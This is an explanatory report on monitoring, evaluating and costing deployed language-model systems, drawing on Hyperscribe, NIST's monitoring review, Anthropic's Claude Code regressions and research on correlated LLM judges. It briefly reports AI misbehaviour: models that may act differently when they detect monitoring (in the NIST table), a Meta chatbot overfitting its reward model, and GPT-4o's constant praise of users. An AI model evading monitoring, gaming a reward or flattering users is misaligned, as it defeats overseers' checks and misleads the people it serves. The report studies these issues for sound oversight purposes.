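Suppose the furniture shop's assistant gets 90% of delivery questions right and 90% of all other questions. Before Christmas, delivery questions rise from 20% to 40% of the total. The inputs have changed a great deal, but accuracy is still 90%. Then the shop shortens its return period, and the assistant keeps giving the old one. Accuracy on return questions falls sharply, but a test on the inputs detects no change because customers are asking the same questions in the same words.

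In medicine, an AI system can change the outcomes it predicts. Dolin and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. Extra care keeps some of them from returning, and these better outcomes then lead the model to wrongly rate such patients as low risk even without the extra care.

A stable average can also hide a loss of accuracy in one group of cases. Suppose the shop's staff check 1,000 answers in each of two months, including 100 about warranties, and 900 are right both times. If correct warranty answers fall from 90 to 72 while correct answers on other topics rise from 810 to 828, the average stays at 90%. Dolin and colleagues therefore add a joint test of the cases and whether each prediction was correct, which can detect a loss in one group of patients even when the overall score is steady.

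Detecting a change in the inputs doesn't require correct answers, but testing performance does, and in medicine those answers may be expensive or arrive months later. One option is to use a substitute that arrives sooner, such as whether a patient returned to hospital within 30 days instead of 90. Another is to have experts label the cases where the model's predictions are least certain. Substitutes can be wrong, though, and may become less accurate over time.

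Even when labels are available, a small number of them will reveal only large drops in accuracy. If the shop's staff check 200 random answers a month and about 90% are right, accuracy could easily differ by as much as six points between two months by chance. With 2,000 answers a month, that margin shrinks to about two points.

Data tests have the opposite problem on a busy service, where they can flag changes too small to matter. With 28,000 conversations a week, a rise in delivery questions from 20% to 21% would be statistically significant. The performance test avoids this by allowing for a tolerable drop, and a data test should also set a minimum size of change. Running many tests at once creates more false alarms, so Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that limit them.

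In their proposed sequence, a team tests for performance loss only after it finds a significant change in the data. That may be reasonable for a fixed model that a hospital runs itself. But this sequence would have missed all three of Anthropic's bugs, because neither the questions nor the right answers had changed. Any organisation that rents a model should test performance on a regular schedule, whatever the data tests show, since the provider may change the model without notice.

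Dolin and colleagues deliberately limit their proposal to predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk, and exclude language models. The distinction between data change and performance loss still applies to a chatbot, but the guaranteed error rates do not hold if an unreliable judge supplies the labels. Even in medicine, such monitoring is uncommon. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

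### Suspending a model when its scores fall

Most monitoring systems alert a person, who decides what to do. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) presents govllm, an open-source program that can automatically suspend a model when its live scores drop.

The organisation first chooses criteria for each use, such as transparency and data privacy, and gives each one a weight and a minimum score. After every reply, an LLM judge scores each criterion from 0 to 1, and the program calculates a weighted total. A model that falls below the minimum on any criterion becomes ineligible for that use, however high its total. Suppose transparency and human oversight each have a weight of 0.4 and privacy has 0.2. A model that scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40 respectively has a total of 0.84, but it would be ineligible if the minimum for privacy were 0.70.

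A model starts in a test zone and goes into production only after it meets the thresholds there and a person approves it. If its live score later falls below a set level, the program moves it into quarantine without waiting for approval, and it stays there until someone has diagnosed the problem and retested the model. Suspending a model without approval makes sense when a bad answer does more harm than an interruption, provided that another model or a member of staff can take over.

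The weak point is the model used as a judge. Dussert tested four small models on 49 cases with known answers, using yes-or-no questions. Averaged over three question orders, the judges agreed with the known answers between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Dussert chose small models so that organisations could run them on their own computers and wouldn't have to send conversations elsewhere. Larger judges might do better, but sending them private conversations could create the legal problem the program is supposed to prevent.

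Dussert built the automatic quarantine but did not test it on production data, so nobody knows how often it would suspend a good model or leave a bad one running. A live score can fall because users have started asking harder questions, so a team should rerun a fixed benchmark on the production system before concluding that the model has got worse.

### What NIST found missing

For their review of monitoring, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025. The participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. The team also reviewed 87 papers and sorted the material into six categories of monitoring.

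| Category | Question | Main gaps and barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few good sets of correct answers; drift is hard to detect |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs spread over many machines; hidden labour costs |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people and of high quality? | Little knowledge of who the users are, what they want and how they change |
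| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Models may behave differently when they detect monitoring |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service; complex, changing rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit; the effects of openly released models are hard to follow |

Service health falls under the operational category, and most of the other checks described above fall under functionality. A team could therefore run all four layers well and still know little about how the system affects its users. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be relatively underexplored, because they came up more often among participants than in the literature, and participants listed more unsolved problems in this category than in any other.

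Some problems affect all six categories. Monitoring methods have no widely trusted standards, and one participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others asked what an organisation should do after finding an anomaly, or how large a deviation should trigger a review. Monitoring also costs money and needs skilled staff, while competition rewards companies for releasing products quickly.

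Information is also split between organisations. The furniture shop can read its customers' conversations but knows nothing about the servers, which the model provider can inspect. The provider, however, does not know the shop's return policy. Unless they share what they see, each may have only part of the evidence for a fault, and neither may recognise it. Rao and colleagues found few incentives to share, partly because incident reports can reveal trade secrets or expose a company to legal claims.

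The review collects opinions and published arguments, so it cannot show how common each problem is or which solution works. But months before Anthropic's bugs, workshop participants had already named several of the difficulties the company would face, including complicated infrastructure, privacy limits and telling a real decline from normal variation.

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the main high-risk rules. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems in eight listed areas, such as recruitment, and August 2028 for the remaining high-risk systems, which are mainly AI built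 into regulated products. However, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the monitoring and reporting duties as applicable to some of those products since 2 August 2026. Companies that sell them should get legal advice before assuming they have until 2028. The monitoring duty may also have become more flexible, since a summary of the proposed amendment from the Council of the EU included dropping the requirement for a standard monitoring plan.

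## What does cost tracking add, and what happens when savings drive changes?

Benchmarks, feedback and monitoring cost money on top of what an organisation pays to run the system. It helps to track running and governance costs separately because they grow for different reasons. Running costs rise with use, since twice as many conversations need roughly twice as many tokens. Governance costs depend mostly on how many versions a team tests and how many test cases it writes. If the furniture shop combines them, a month with three benchmark runs will look like a month in which the assistant became more expensive to run.

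### What it cost to govern Hyperscribe

Shah and colleagues spent $25,334 on computing for the benchmark and its experiments, and the clinicians spent 919 hours.

| Item | Cost | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Building the 823 cases | $320 | Once |
| 823 rubrics written by o3 | $14 | Once |
| Clinicians' work on rubrics | 919 hours | Once, apart from later additions |
| Generating about 57,600 notes | $15,000 for all seven versions | Repeated for every version |
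| Scoring those notes | $10,000 for all seven versions | Repeated for every version |

The team spent about $3,600 per version generating and scoring the notes. Scoring added 67 cents to every dollar spent on generation.

Reporting the clinicians' work in hours rather than dollars makes the total cost look smaller than it was. In the companion paper, Shah and colleagues value this time at $100 an hour. The clinicians spent an average of 17.7 minutes, or $29.50, on each rubric that passed the best-and-worst rule. At the same rate, all 919 hours cost $91,900, more than three and a half times the computing bill.

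Each rubric in the finished benchmark cost even more, about $56, because the team used only 1,646 of the 3,108 passing rubrics that the clinicians produced.

A rubric written by o3 cost about $0.02, and Shah and colleagues put the gap between that and a clinician's rubric at roughly a thousandfold. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the clinicians' figure covers studying the case, choosing the best and worst notes, and making sure the rubric could separate them, while o3's rubrics went through no such check. A team that wanted the same assurance about o3's rubrics would have to pay clinicians for some of that work.

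Most of the clinicians' hours are a one-off expense. At $3,600 a version, the total computing cost would exceed the cost of the clinicians' time after about 26 versions, provided nobody had to add or correct rubrics.

The account excludes the engineers' time and the hours staff spent investigating the 107 comments, so the full cost of governance was higher. It also doesn't give the cost of running Hyperscribe in live consultations. The closest available figure is the computing cost of 26 cents per benchmark note, and most of those notes cover only a few minutes of conversation.

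### Two attempts to make the notes cheaper

Version 6 of Hyperscribe sent the simpler stages to smaller models. It used about as many tokens as before, but they were cheaper, so the estimated cost fell by 20–30%, depending on the supplier. The median score was 94.8%, compared with 94.7% for version 5. Version 7 had shorter prompts, which reduced prompt tokens by 4–6% from the baseline, and its median score was 94.3%.

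Shortening the prompts saved little money. A typical note took about 40,000 prompt tokens and 11,500 output tokens. If output tokens cost four times as much as prompt tokens, as they do for o3, the prompts account for a little under half the bill. Cutting them by 5% therefore saves about 2%, or 0.6 cents a note. Hyperscribe would have to write about 600,000 notes of that size to recover the test's $3,600 cost. The smaller models save between 5 and 8 cents a note, so their test would pay for itself after roughly 45,000 to 70,000 notes.

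*Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) tested agents on 40 tasks and also found that changing the model mattered more than shortening the written instructions. Shorter instructions did not make the agents cheaper. With one set of instructions, moving from a small model to a large one raised the success rate by 26.7 percentage points and the cost by nearly 3 cents a task.

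The scores for version 6 are reassuring about ordinary notes, but a smaller model is most likely to struggle with difficult notes, which barely affect the median. Comparing how many notes scored below 50% in versions 5 and 6 would have been a better test.

The saving is also very small compared with the cost of a clinician's time. At $100 an hour, 5 to 8 cents pays for two or three seconds. If the smaller models made a doctor spend three seconds longer correcting each note, the practice would lose money overall. Shah and colleagues did not measure editing time, so it is unknown whether this happened.

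### Why the price of a call misleads

A cheaper call to a model saves money only if it doesn't create more work elsewhere. A simple way to include that work is

$$\text{expected cost} = \text{price per call} + \text{failure rate} \times \text{cost of repairing a failure}$$

Suppose version A of the furniture shop's assistant costs $0.10 per conversation and fails 5% of the time. Version B costs $0.07 and fails 8% of the time. Each failure takes $2 of staff time to fix.

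$$\text{A: } 0.10 + 0.05 \times 2 = \$0.20 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.07 + 0.08 \times 2 = \$0.23$$

Version B costs 30% less per call but 15% more overall. At 4,000 conversations a day, switching to it would cut the model provider's daily bill by $120 and raise daily repair costs by $240. If the repairs come out of the customer-service budget, the team that runs the assistant could report a saving while the shop lost $120 a day.

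The two versions break even when a repair costs $1. Below that, B is the better buy, and failures are sometimes cheap. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, divides the cost of three attempts at every task by the number of tasks an agent solved all three times. Gemini 3 Flash cost $0.31 per solved task but solved only 48.4% of the tasks all three times. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 70.8% but cost $2.67 per solved task. If a failure wastes only tokens, Flash is much cheaper. On the same figures, Opus becomes the cheaper choice once each task that an agent can't solve reliably costs about $8 to put right, which is less than five minutes of somebody's time at $100 an hour.

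The ranking also depends on how reliable the system has to be. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.6-sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, at $0.127, but ranked third on cost per task solved all 20 times. GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth on the first measure and second on the other. A shop that can tolerate an occasional failure might reasonably buy a different model from a hospital that cannot.

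Failed attempts can use more computing than successful ones. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which had AI agents attempt a software task, the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens and the median completed run 81,510. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), failed runs cost only 1.27 times as much as successful ones but took about four times as long. The first paper's main cost figures cover only completed runs, and it reports the cost of failures separately. That is a clear way to compare tools, but a budget has to cover every attempt.

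Retries raise the success rate, but at an increasing cost per completed task. In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) studied restarting each failed task from scratch, up to a fixed number of attempts. For one coding agent, allowing four attempts instead of one raised the completion rate from 59.7% to 70.0%, while the cost per completed task rose from about $0.70 to $1.32. Spending per task, including failures, rose from about $0.42 to $0.92, but the agent completed only about one more task in ten, so each extra completion cost around $5. Easy tasks tend to succeed on the first attempt, which leaves the hard ones for later attempts. Hyperscribe's retries probably work better because they mostly repair badly formatted output.

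### When use outgrows the budget

Organisations can lose track of spending even when each call is cheap. Bratton (2026), in *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*, reported that Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget within a few months, mainly because its engineers had adopted AI coding tools. Angelo (2026), in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*, added that the company had encouraged this with an internal leaderboard that ranked teams by how much they used the tools. Such a ranking rewards people for using tokens, regardless of the code's quality.

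Uber knew what it was spending, but its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was very hard to connect the rise in use with more useful features for customers. The company did not know what a useful result cost.

In June, Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported that Uber had limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool. Willison (2026), in a blog post on the article, points out that Uber would have set its budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular these tools would become. Poor control may therefore not have been the main problem.

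By August, Uber had lowered its cost per token while quadrupling the number of employees who used the most advanced tools. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company made better use of caching, changed the default model and showed engineers what they were spending. Uber did not disclose whether its total computing use had risen or fallen. Rogelberg also cites figures from the consultancy Bain & Co. showing that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%, which together would nearly triple a company's bill.

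### Three savings that made Claude Code worse

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic also adjusted caching and default settings, among other things, in Claude Code, with worse results. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that were meant to reduce delays, token use or verbosity, but all three lowered quality. These faults were in the product built around the models, whereas the bugs of 2025 were in the infrastructure that runs them.

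| Released | Change | Purpose | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lower default reasoning effort | Shorter delays and fewer tokens | 7 April |
| 26 March | Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions | Cheaper and faster resumption | 10 April |
| 16 April | A word limit on replies | Less verbose output | 20 April |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it answers. At the "high" setting, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, "medium" was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and the company made it the default and explained the change in a message in the product.

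Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team defended medium on Hacker News as a "sweet spot" for most users. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the higher default and called the switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic's internal tests had measured a loss of quality in this case, and the company had decided to accept it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* is therefore a little unfair when it reports that internal testing caught none of the three problems. A loss that is slight on average may be severe for people with the hardest work, who are probably also the most likely to notice it.

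The second change involved prompt caching. In a long session, Claude Code sends much of the same text to the model with every request. To avoid reprocessing it, Anthropic's servers keep a temporary copy, the cache, which expires after a period of inactivity. The first message after a long break therefore costs more, because the servers must reprocess the whole session. Anthropic planned to reduce that cost by deleting Claude's old reasoning from the session only once, when the user returned after more than an hour.

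A bug caused the software to keep deleting earlier reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices.

The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and trial use by staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic calls such sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, reported having 11 of them open and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones.

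The third change came with the release of Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's standing prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a command) and 100 words in final replies, unless the task required a longer reply. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions.

While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction in the release of 20 April. The original tests may have covered the wrong tasks or had too few cases to detect a drop that small, but Anthropic does not say which.

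### What one user's logs showed

The most detailed outside evidence came from an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files. InfoQ credits it to Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip company AMD (PC Gamer, *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*). According to a full version, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), Claude itself wrote the analysis from the user's logs.

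From 30 January to 12 February, Claude read 6.6 files for each one it edited. From 8 to 23 March, it read only 2.0. Over the same interval, the user's interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls. These measures are useful because anyone with the logs can count them without judging the code.

InfoQ finds that the symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes, but the dates match less well. Reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the period from 13 February to 7 March, most of which came before the first change. The logs end on 1 April, two weeks before the third change. Cherny mentioned another possible cause, which is that on 9 February Opus 4.6 began to adjust the length of its own thinking. The user had also gone from running at most three sessions at once to ten or more. The audit is therefore good evidence that one heavy user's results got worse, but weak evidence of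 what caused the decline.

The audit's cost figures are less reliable. The estimated price of the user's computing rose from $345 in February to $42,121 in March, although the number of prompts hardly changed. The audit attributes this partly to more sessions and partly to wasted attempts. But it lists 5,608 prompts for February and only 1,498 requests to the model. Every prompt should produce at least one request, so some of February's records are probably missing. The audit is still right that a model thinking less per request can cost more in total if it needs several requests to do what used to take one.

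### A bill that pointed to a bug

The caching bug also made Claude Code more expensive to use, because a change meant to make one message cheaper raised the cost of all the later ones. Each time the software deleted some reasoning, the text it sent no longer matched the cached copy, so the servers had to process it again at the full rate. Anthropic believes this explains separate reports that users were reaching their usage limits faster than expected. At the Opus prices that benvanik used, 100,000 tokens cost $0.15 from the cache and $1.50 without it.

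Here a cost signal pointed to a quality fault. A chart of the share of input tokens read from the cache, split by software version and by whether the session had been idle, would probably have shown a fall soon after 26 March, without anyone having to judge whether Claude's code had got worse.

Anthropic first interpreted the signal differently. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude Code's usage drain comes down to peak-hour caps*, Lydia Hallie of Anthropic attributed the drain mainly to tighter limits at busy times and very long sessions. She advised users to choose a cheaper model, start fresh sessions and turn off extended thinking when they didn't need it. The explanation was plausible, since Anthropic had tightened the limits, but it gave users no reason to connect the drain with Claude's forgetfulness.

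On 27 February, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that an earlier bug in prompt caching had used up people's limits too quickly, and that Anthropic had fixed it about a day after releasing it. On 12 April, Cherny replied to a complaint by cmaster11 (2026), *Pro Max 5x quota exhausted in 1.5 hours despite moderate usage*, and listed expensive cache misses in old sessions among the main causes of the latest drain on limits. Anthropic had fixed the new bug two days earlier.

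### Anthropic's remedies

Some customers suspected that Anthropic had made the changes because it was short of computing power. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, quotes the company's reply that demand had stretched its infrastructure but that the faults had "specific technical causes". Both accounts could be true, and a company short of capacity might well have made the same three changes as one that only wanted faster replies.

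Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits on 23 April and promised that more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the standing prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. Changes that might reduce intelligence would also have an observation period and a gradual rollout.

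The company is also improving its automated code review. When engineers gave Opus 4.7 the faulty caching change and all the relevant code, it found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. The review tool will therefore have access to more of the company's code.

These measures address the second and third faults well. Broader tests would have helped less with the first, because Anthropic already knew that medium effort was slightly worse. For such trade-offs, it would also need to decide in advance how much quality it would give up for a given saving, and for which users.

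## Why combine the channels, and which should win when they disagree?

Shah and colleagues argue for using all four channels because they differ in data, timescale and sensitivity. Benchmarks test every version the same way but don't cover live use. Clinicians' comments come from live use, but they arrive too irregularly for an even comparison between versions. Technical monitoring covers reliability in real time, and cost tracking shows whether the organisation can afford to keep running the system.

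Their clearest evidence is the redesign of Hyperscribe's recording buttons, which dealt with complaints the benchmark could not have revealed. They do not report how many faults each channel found first or found alone, so it is hard to tell how much each one added.

Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, divides the work more simply, with tests before release catching known kinds of failure and live monitoring catching new ones. The table below gives more detail.

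| Channel | What it records | How soon it reports | Smallest fault it can reveal | Typical false alarm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests | Scores on fixed cases | Minutes to days, before release | One failed case, if a case covers the fault | Chance variation, or a changed judge | Anything outside its cases |
| User feedback | What users notice and report | Minutes for one complaint, weeks or months for a trend | One bad answer, if a user describes it | A user dislikes a correct answer | Errors that users do not notice |
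| Operational monitoring | Timing, failures and traffic for every request | Seconds for a crash, weeks for a slow shift | One broken reply, or a shift larger than normal variation | A seasonal change in questions | Wrong answers in the right format |
| Cost tracking | Tokens, bills and staff time | Hours for tokens, a month for invoices | A rise larger than normal variation in use | A busy week | Whether the money bought good answers |

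How small a fault each channel can reveal also depends on how the team groups its data.

### One fault in four channels

Suppose the furniture shop has grown, and its assistant now answers 10,000 requests a day. Customers leave feedback on 1% of the replies, and 20% of that feedback is negative, so on an ordinary day the shop receives 100 pieces of feedback, 20 of them negative.

An engineer then changes how the assistant looks up spare parts, and it starts recommending parts for the wrong furniture. Spare parts account for 2% of requests, or 200 a day, which produce two pieces of feedback. The share that is negative rises from 20% to 80%, so the expected number of negative pieces rises from 0.4 to 1.6 a day for spare parts and from 20 to 21.2 for the whole shop.

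Daily totals also vary by chance. If each of 100 pieces of feedback has a 20% chance of being negative, the standard deviation of the daily total is

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} = 4$$

A rise of 1.2 is less than a third of that, so nobody would notice it on a daily chart. Averaging over *n* days reduces the standard deviation to $4/\sqrt{n}$. By a common standard, a test should have a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. To meet it, the rise must be 2.8 times the standard deviation of the average (1.96 for the first condition plus 0.84 for the second):

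$$1.2 = 2.8 \times \frac{4}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 4}{1.2}\right)^2 \approx 87 \text{ days}$$

This calculation is optimistic in some ways. It assumes that the shop knows its normal rate exactly. If the shop had to estimate that rate from an equally long period before the fault, it would need about 174 days on each side. The calculation also assumes exactly 100 pieces of feedback every day. If that number varies at random too, the standard deviation is nearer 4.5 and the wait is about 109 days. Finally, it assumes a single test at the end, because checking every day would make false alarms more likely.

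In another way it may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that customers who get a wrong answer are no more likely than anyone else to leave feedback. If they were five times as likely, daily negatives would rise to 27.6, and about two days would be enough.

The wait also shrinks if the shop tracks feedback about spare parts separately, because chance variation in the other 98 pieces no longer hides the change. Suppose the shop collects six pieces of spare-parts feedback, which takes about three days, and raises an alarm if at least four are negative. This rule would detect the fault 90% of the time and give a false alarm 1.7% of the time. These are exact probabilities, because six pieces are too few for the formula above.

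If the shop watched 50 categories of this size under the same rule, it would get almost one false alarm every three days. Requiring seven negatives out of ten instead would take about five days and still detect the fault 88% of the time, with a 4% chance of a false alarm anywhere in the 50 categories. A member of staff who read the comments might find the fault on the first day if a customer wrote "these hinges are for a different wardrobe".

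The other channels could stay normal throughout. The shop's benchmark has 450 cases, and if none is about spare parts, the score will be the same before and after the change. If nine cases were about spare parts and the new version failed them all, the shop's rule that no topic may lose more than two cases would have stopped the release.

The error counter also stays at its usual level, because the replies arrive on time and in the right format. Monitoring would work much better if the shop counted requests for a human by topic. If the share of spare-parts customers asking for a human rose from 12% to 40%, the daily count would rise from 24 to 80. This count covers all 200 customers, compared with two for feedback.

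At $0.10 a request, the assistant costs $1,000 a day to run. If half the affected customers asked again, they would add $10 a day, less than the normal difference between Monday's bill and Tuesday's. Correcting the wrong answers, at $2 each, could take up to $400 of customer-service staff time a day. The shop would notice this cost only if it also recorded that time by topic.

### When do extra channels help?

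A second channel helps to the extent that it catches faults the first one misses. If channel *i* misses a fault with probability $m_i$, and the channels miss faults independently, the probability that they all miss it is the product

$$P(\text{all miss}) = \prod_i m_i$$

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives this formula for layers of security, and adds that it needs correcting where failures aren't independent. The product can look reassuringly small. For example, five safety techniques that each fail 1% of the time would all fail only once in 10 billion cases if their failures were independent (*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) has a similar example).

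Suppose the shop's benchmark misses 30% of faults, feedback 60%, monitoring 50% and cost tracking 80%. If the misses are independent, only about 7% of faults will be missed by all four channels.

Now suppose that 20% of faults come from mistakes in the shop's own help articles. The people who wrote the test cases took the right answers from those articles, customers have no reason to doubt them, and the replies are well formed and cheap. All four channels miss these faults. If a share *b* of faults lies in a shared blind spot like this, and the channels miss the rest independently, the formula becomes

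$$P(\text{all miss}) = b + (1-b)\prod_i \frac{m_i - b}{1-b}$$

Each channel still misses the same share of faults overall, but together they now miss 21%, three times the earlier share. Asking the returns department to check the articles could bring this below 20%, while adding more channels with the same blind spot never could.

Software engineers have known about this problem for decades. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program, and their versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They ran 48 versions, each of which had passed 200 admission tests, on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent.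 Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification given to every agent.

When Ron and colleagues combined the versions in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures still fell from 387 to 131. Multiplying miss rates together may therefore exaggerate the benefit of using several checks, but checks that aren't fully independent can still be worth having.

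A team can easily give its channels the same blind spot by using one LLM judge to score its benchmark, score live conversations and sort comments. If that judge is wrong, all three results can look normal. Judges from different companies can share errors too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

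Kohli converts such results into an effective number of independent votes,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where *k* is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes. The panel also did no better than its best member, beyond a negligible 0.2 points. Two thirds of the items were ones on which people had disagreed at least moderately, but Kohli calculates that shared difficulty explains little of the shortfall.

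*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result: ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. Choosing a judge from a different developer is still sensible, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models from the same developer share more errors.

Judges may also be least reliable on the faults a team most needs them to catch. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model compare a repaired answer with an unrepaired one. The model picked the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when it could have fixed the fault without a user's complaint, but only 72.2% of the time when it would have needed the complaint. An assistant's own model is therefore likely to miss some of its own faults when used as the judge, so even a few complaints are valuable, as long as a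 person reads them.

### What a disagreement can mean

When benchmark scores are good but complaints are rising, the benchmark may lack the cases behind the complaints. It may also be testing a different system from the one customers use. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), 800 real users of ChatGPT and Gemini asked benchmark questions from their own accounts. The same question could get a markedly different answer there, because these products use stored information about each user.

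Both measurements can also be right. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which 100 people use each of two models to write emails. Both models produce a usable first draft 90% of the time, but the new model's drafts are much better written, so most of its users trust it with a difficult email next, while most users of the old model ask for another routine one. In the second round, the new model succeeds 72% of the time and the old one 83%, even though the two do equally well on routine emails and the new model does better on difficult ones, succeeding 70% of the time against 30%.

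A benchmark compares models on the same tasks, while an A/B test compares each model on the tasks its own users bring, so the two can disagree when the mix of tasks changes. For example, a model's live success rate can rise because it discourages people from asking hard questions. The remedy is to report live results by type of task, along with how the mix has changed. Li shows that the two methods must agree on which model is better if that model's lead on shared tasks is large enough compared with the effect of the changing mix.

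Sometimes the score itself is wrong. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot at Meta. The team trained reward models, which predict which replies people will prefer, and used them both to train the chatbot and to test it. For version 12, the reward model based on users' conversations scored the new replies higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. But in the live A/B test, one measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Another reward model, based on internal conversations, had scored the new replies higher only 43.7% of the time.

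The team concluded that the chatbot had overfitted to the first reward model. The team now treats a large gap between the two, or an unusually high score, as a warning. This is a good habit for any team that uses one measure for both training and testing. But the live measure was engagement, and a fall in engagement does not prove the chatbot had become worse for its users.

When users are happy but experts are worried, which group should prevail depends on what each can judge. Users can judge whether a reply was clear and polite, but not always whether it was true or, as with GPT-4o, whether constant praise is good for them. On such points, the experts' concern should delay the release until someone has turned it into a test. There should be a deadline for doing so, so that a vague doubt cannot block the release indefinitely.

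If a cheaper version scores the same as the current one, the team should work out how large a loss the benchmark could have missed. Suppose a new version saves the shop $0.03 a request, or $300 a day, and the benchmark cannot reliably detect a drop of less than three percentage points. A drop just under that size would mean nearly 300 more wrong answers a day, which would cost almost $600 to repair. So the unchanged score does not show that the new version saves money. The shop needs more test cases, or a trial that measures repair costs directly. Claude Code's word limit is a real example.

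In each of these conflicts, the channel that measures the disputed point most directly should get the most weight. A permanent ranking of the channels would settle some conflicts wrongly. For example, Hyperscribe's rule in effect puts the benchmark first, which works for the wording of a note but not for a pause button.

### Veto, weighted score or human judgement?

One way to decide when the evidence conflicts is a fixed veto, which blocks a release if a particular measure is too bad, however good the others are. It suits severe harms, because no number of better-written notes makes up for putting one patient's allergy in another's chart. A veto agreed in advance is also hard to argue away when a deadline is close. Meta's chatbot team used one for safety, requiring a new model to pass both automated checks and a review by people trying to provoke harmful replies.

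However, every veto is another chance to reject a good change. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule used at the streaming company Spotify. A change goes ahead only if at least one target measure has clearly improved, every "guardrail" measure has demonstrably stayed within its tolerance, no measure has clearly worsened and the experiment was sound.

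Suppose a harmless change has an 80% chance of proving itself on each of ten independent guardrails. Its chance of passing all ten is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$$

Schultzberg and colleagues recommend larger experiments to compensate. With ten guardrails, each test would need about a 98% chance of passing a good change to guarantee an 80% chance overall, which takes a little over twice as many users. A small company may not have that many users, so it should reserve vetoes for the few harms it would never accept in exchange for other gains.

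A weighted score handles ordinary trade-offs better than a veto. It lets a large gain in accuracy outweigh a slightly longer wait, while a veto on waiting time would reject the change for being a tenth of a second over the limit. It also makes a team state how much each measure matters. But Schultzberg and colleagues warn that a good formula usually takes long research and wide agreement within the company, and that a complicated total can be hard to interpret.

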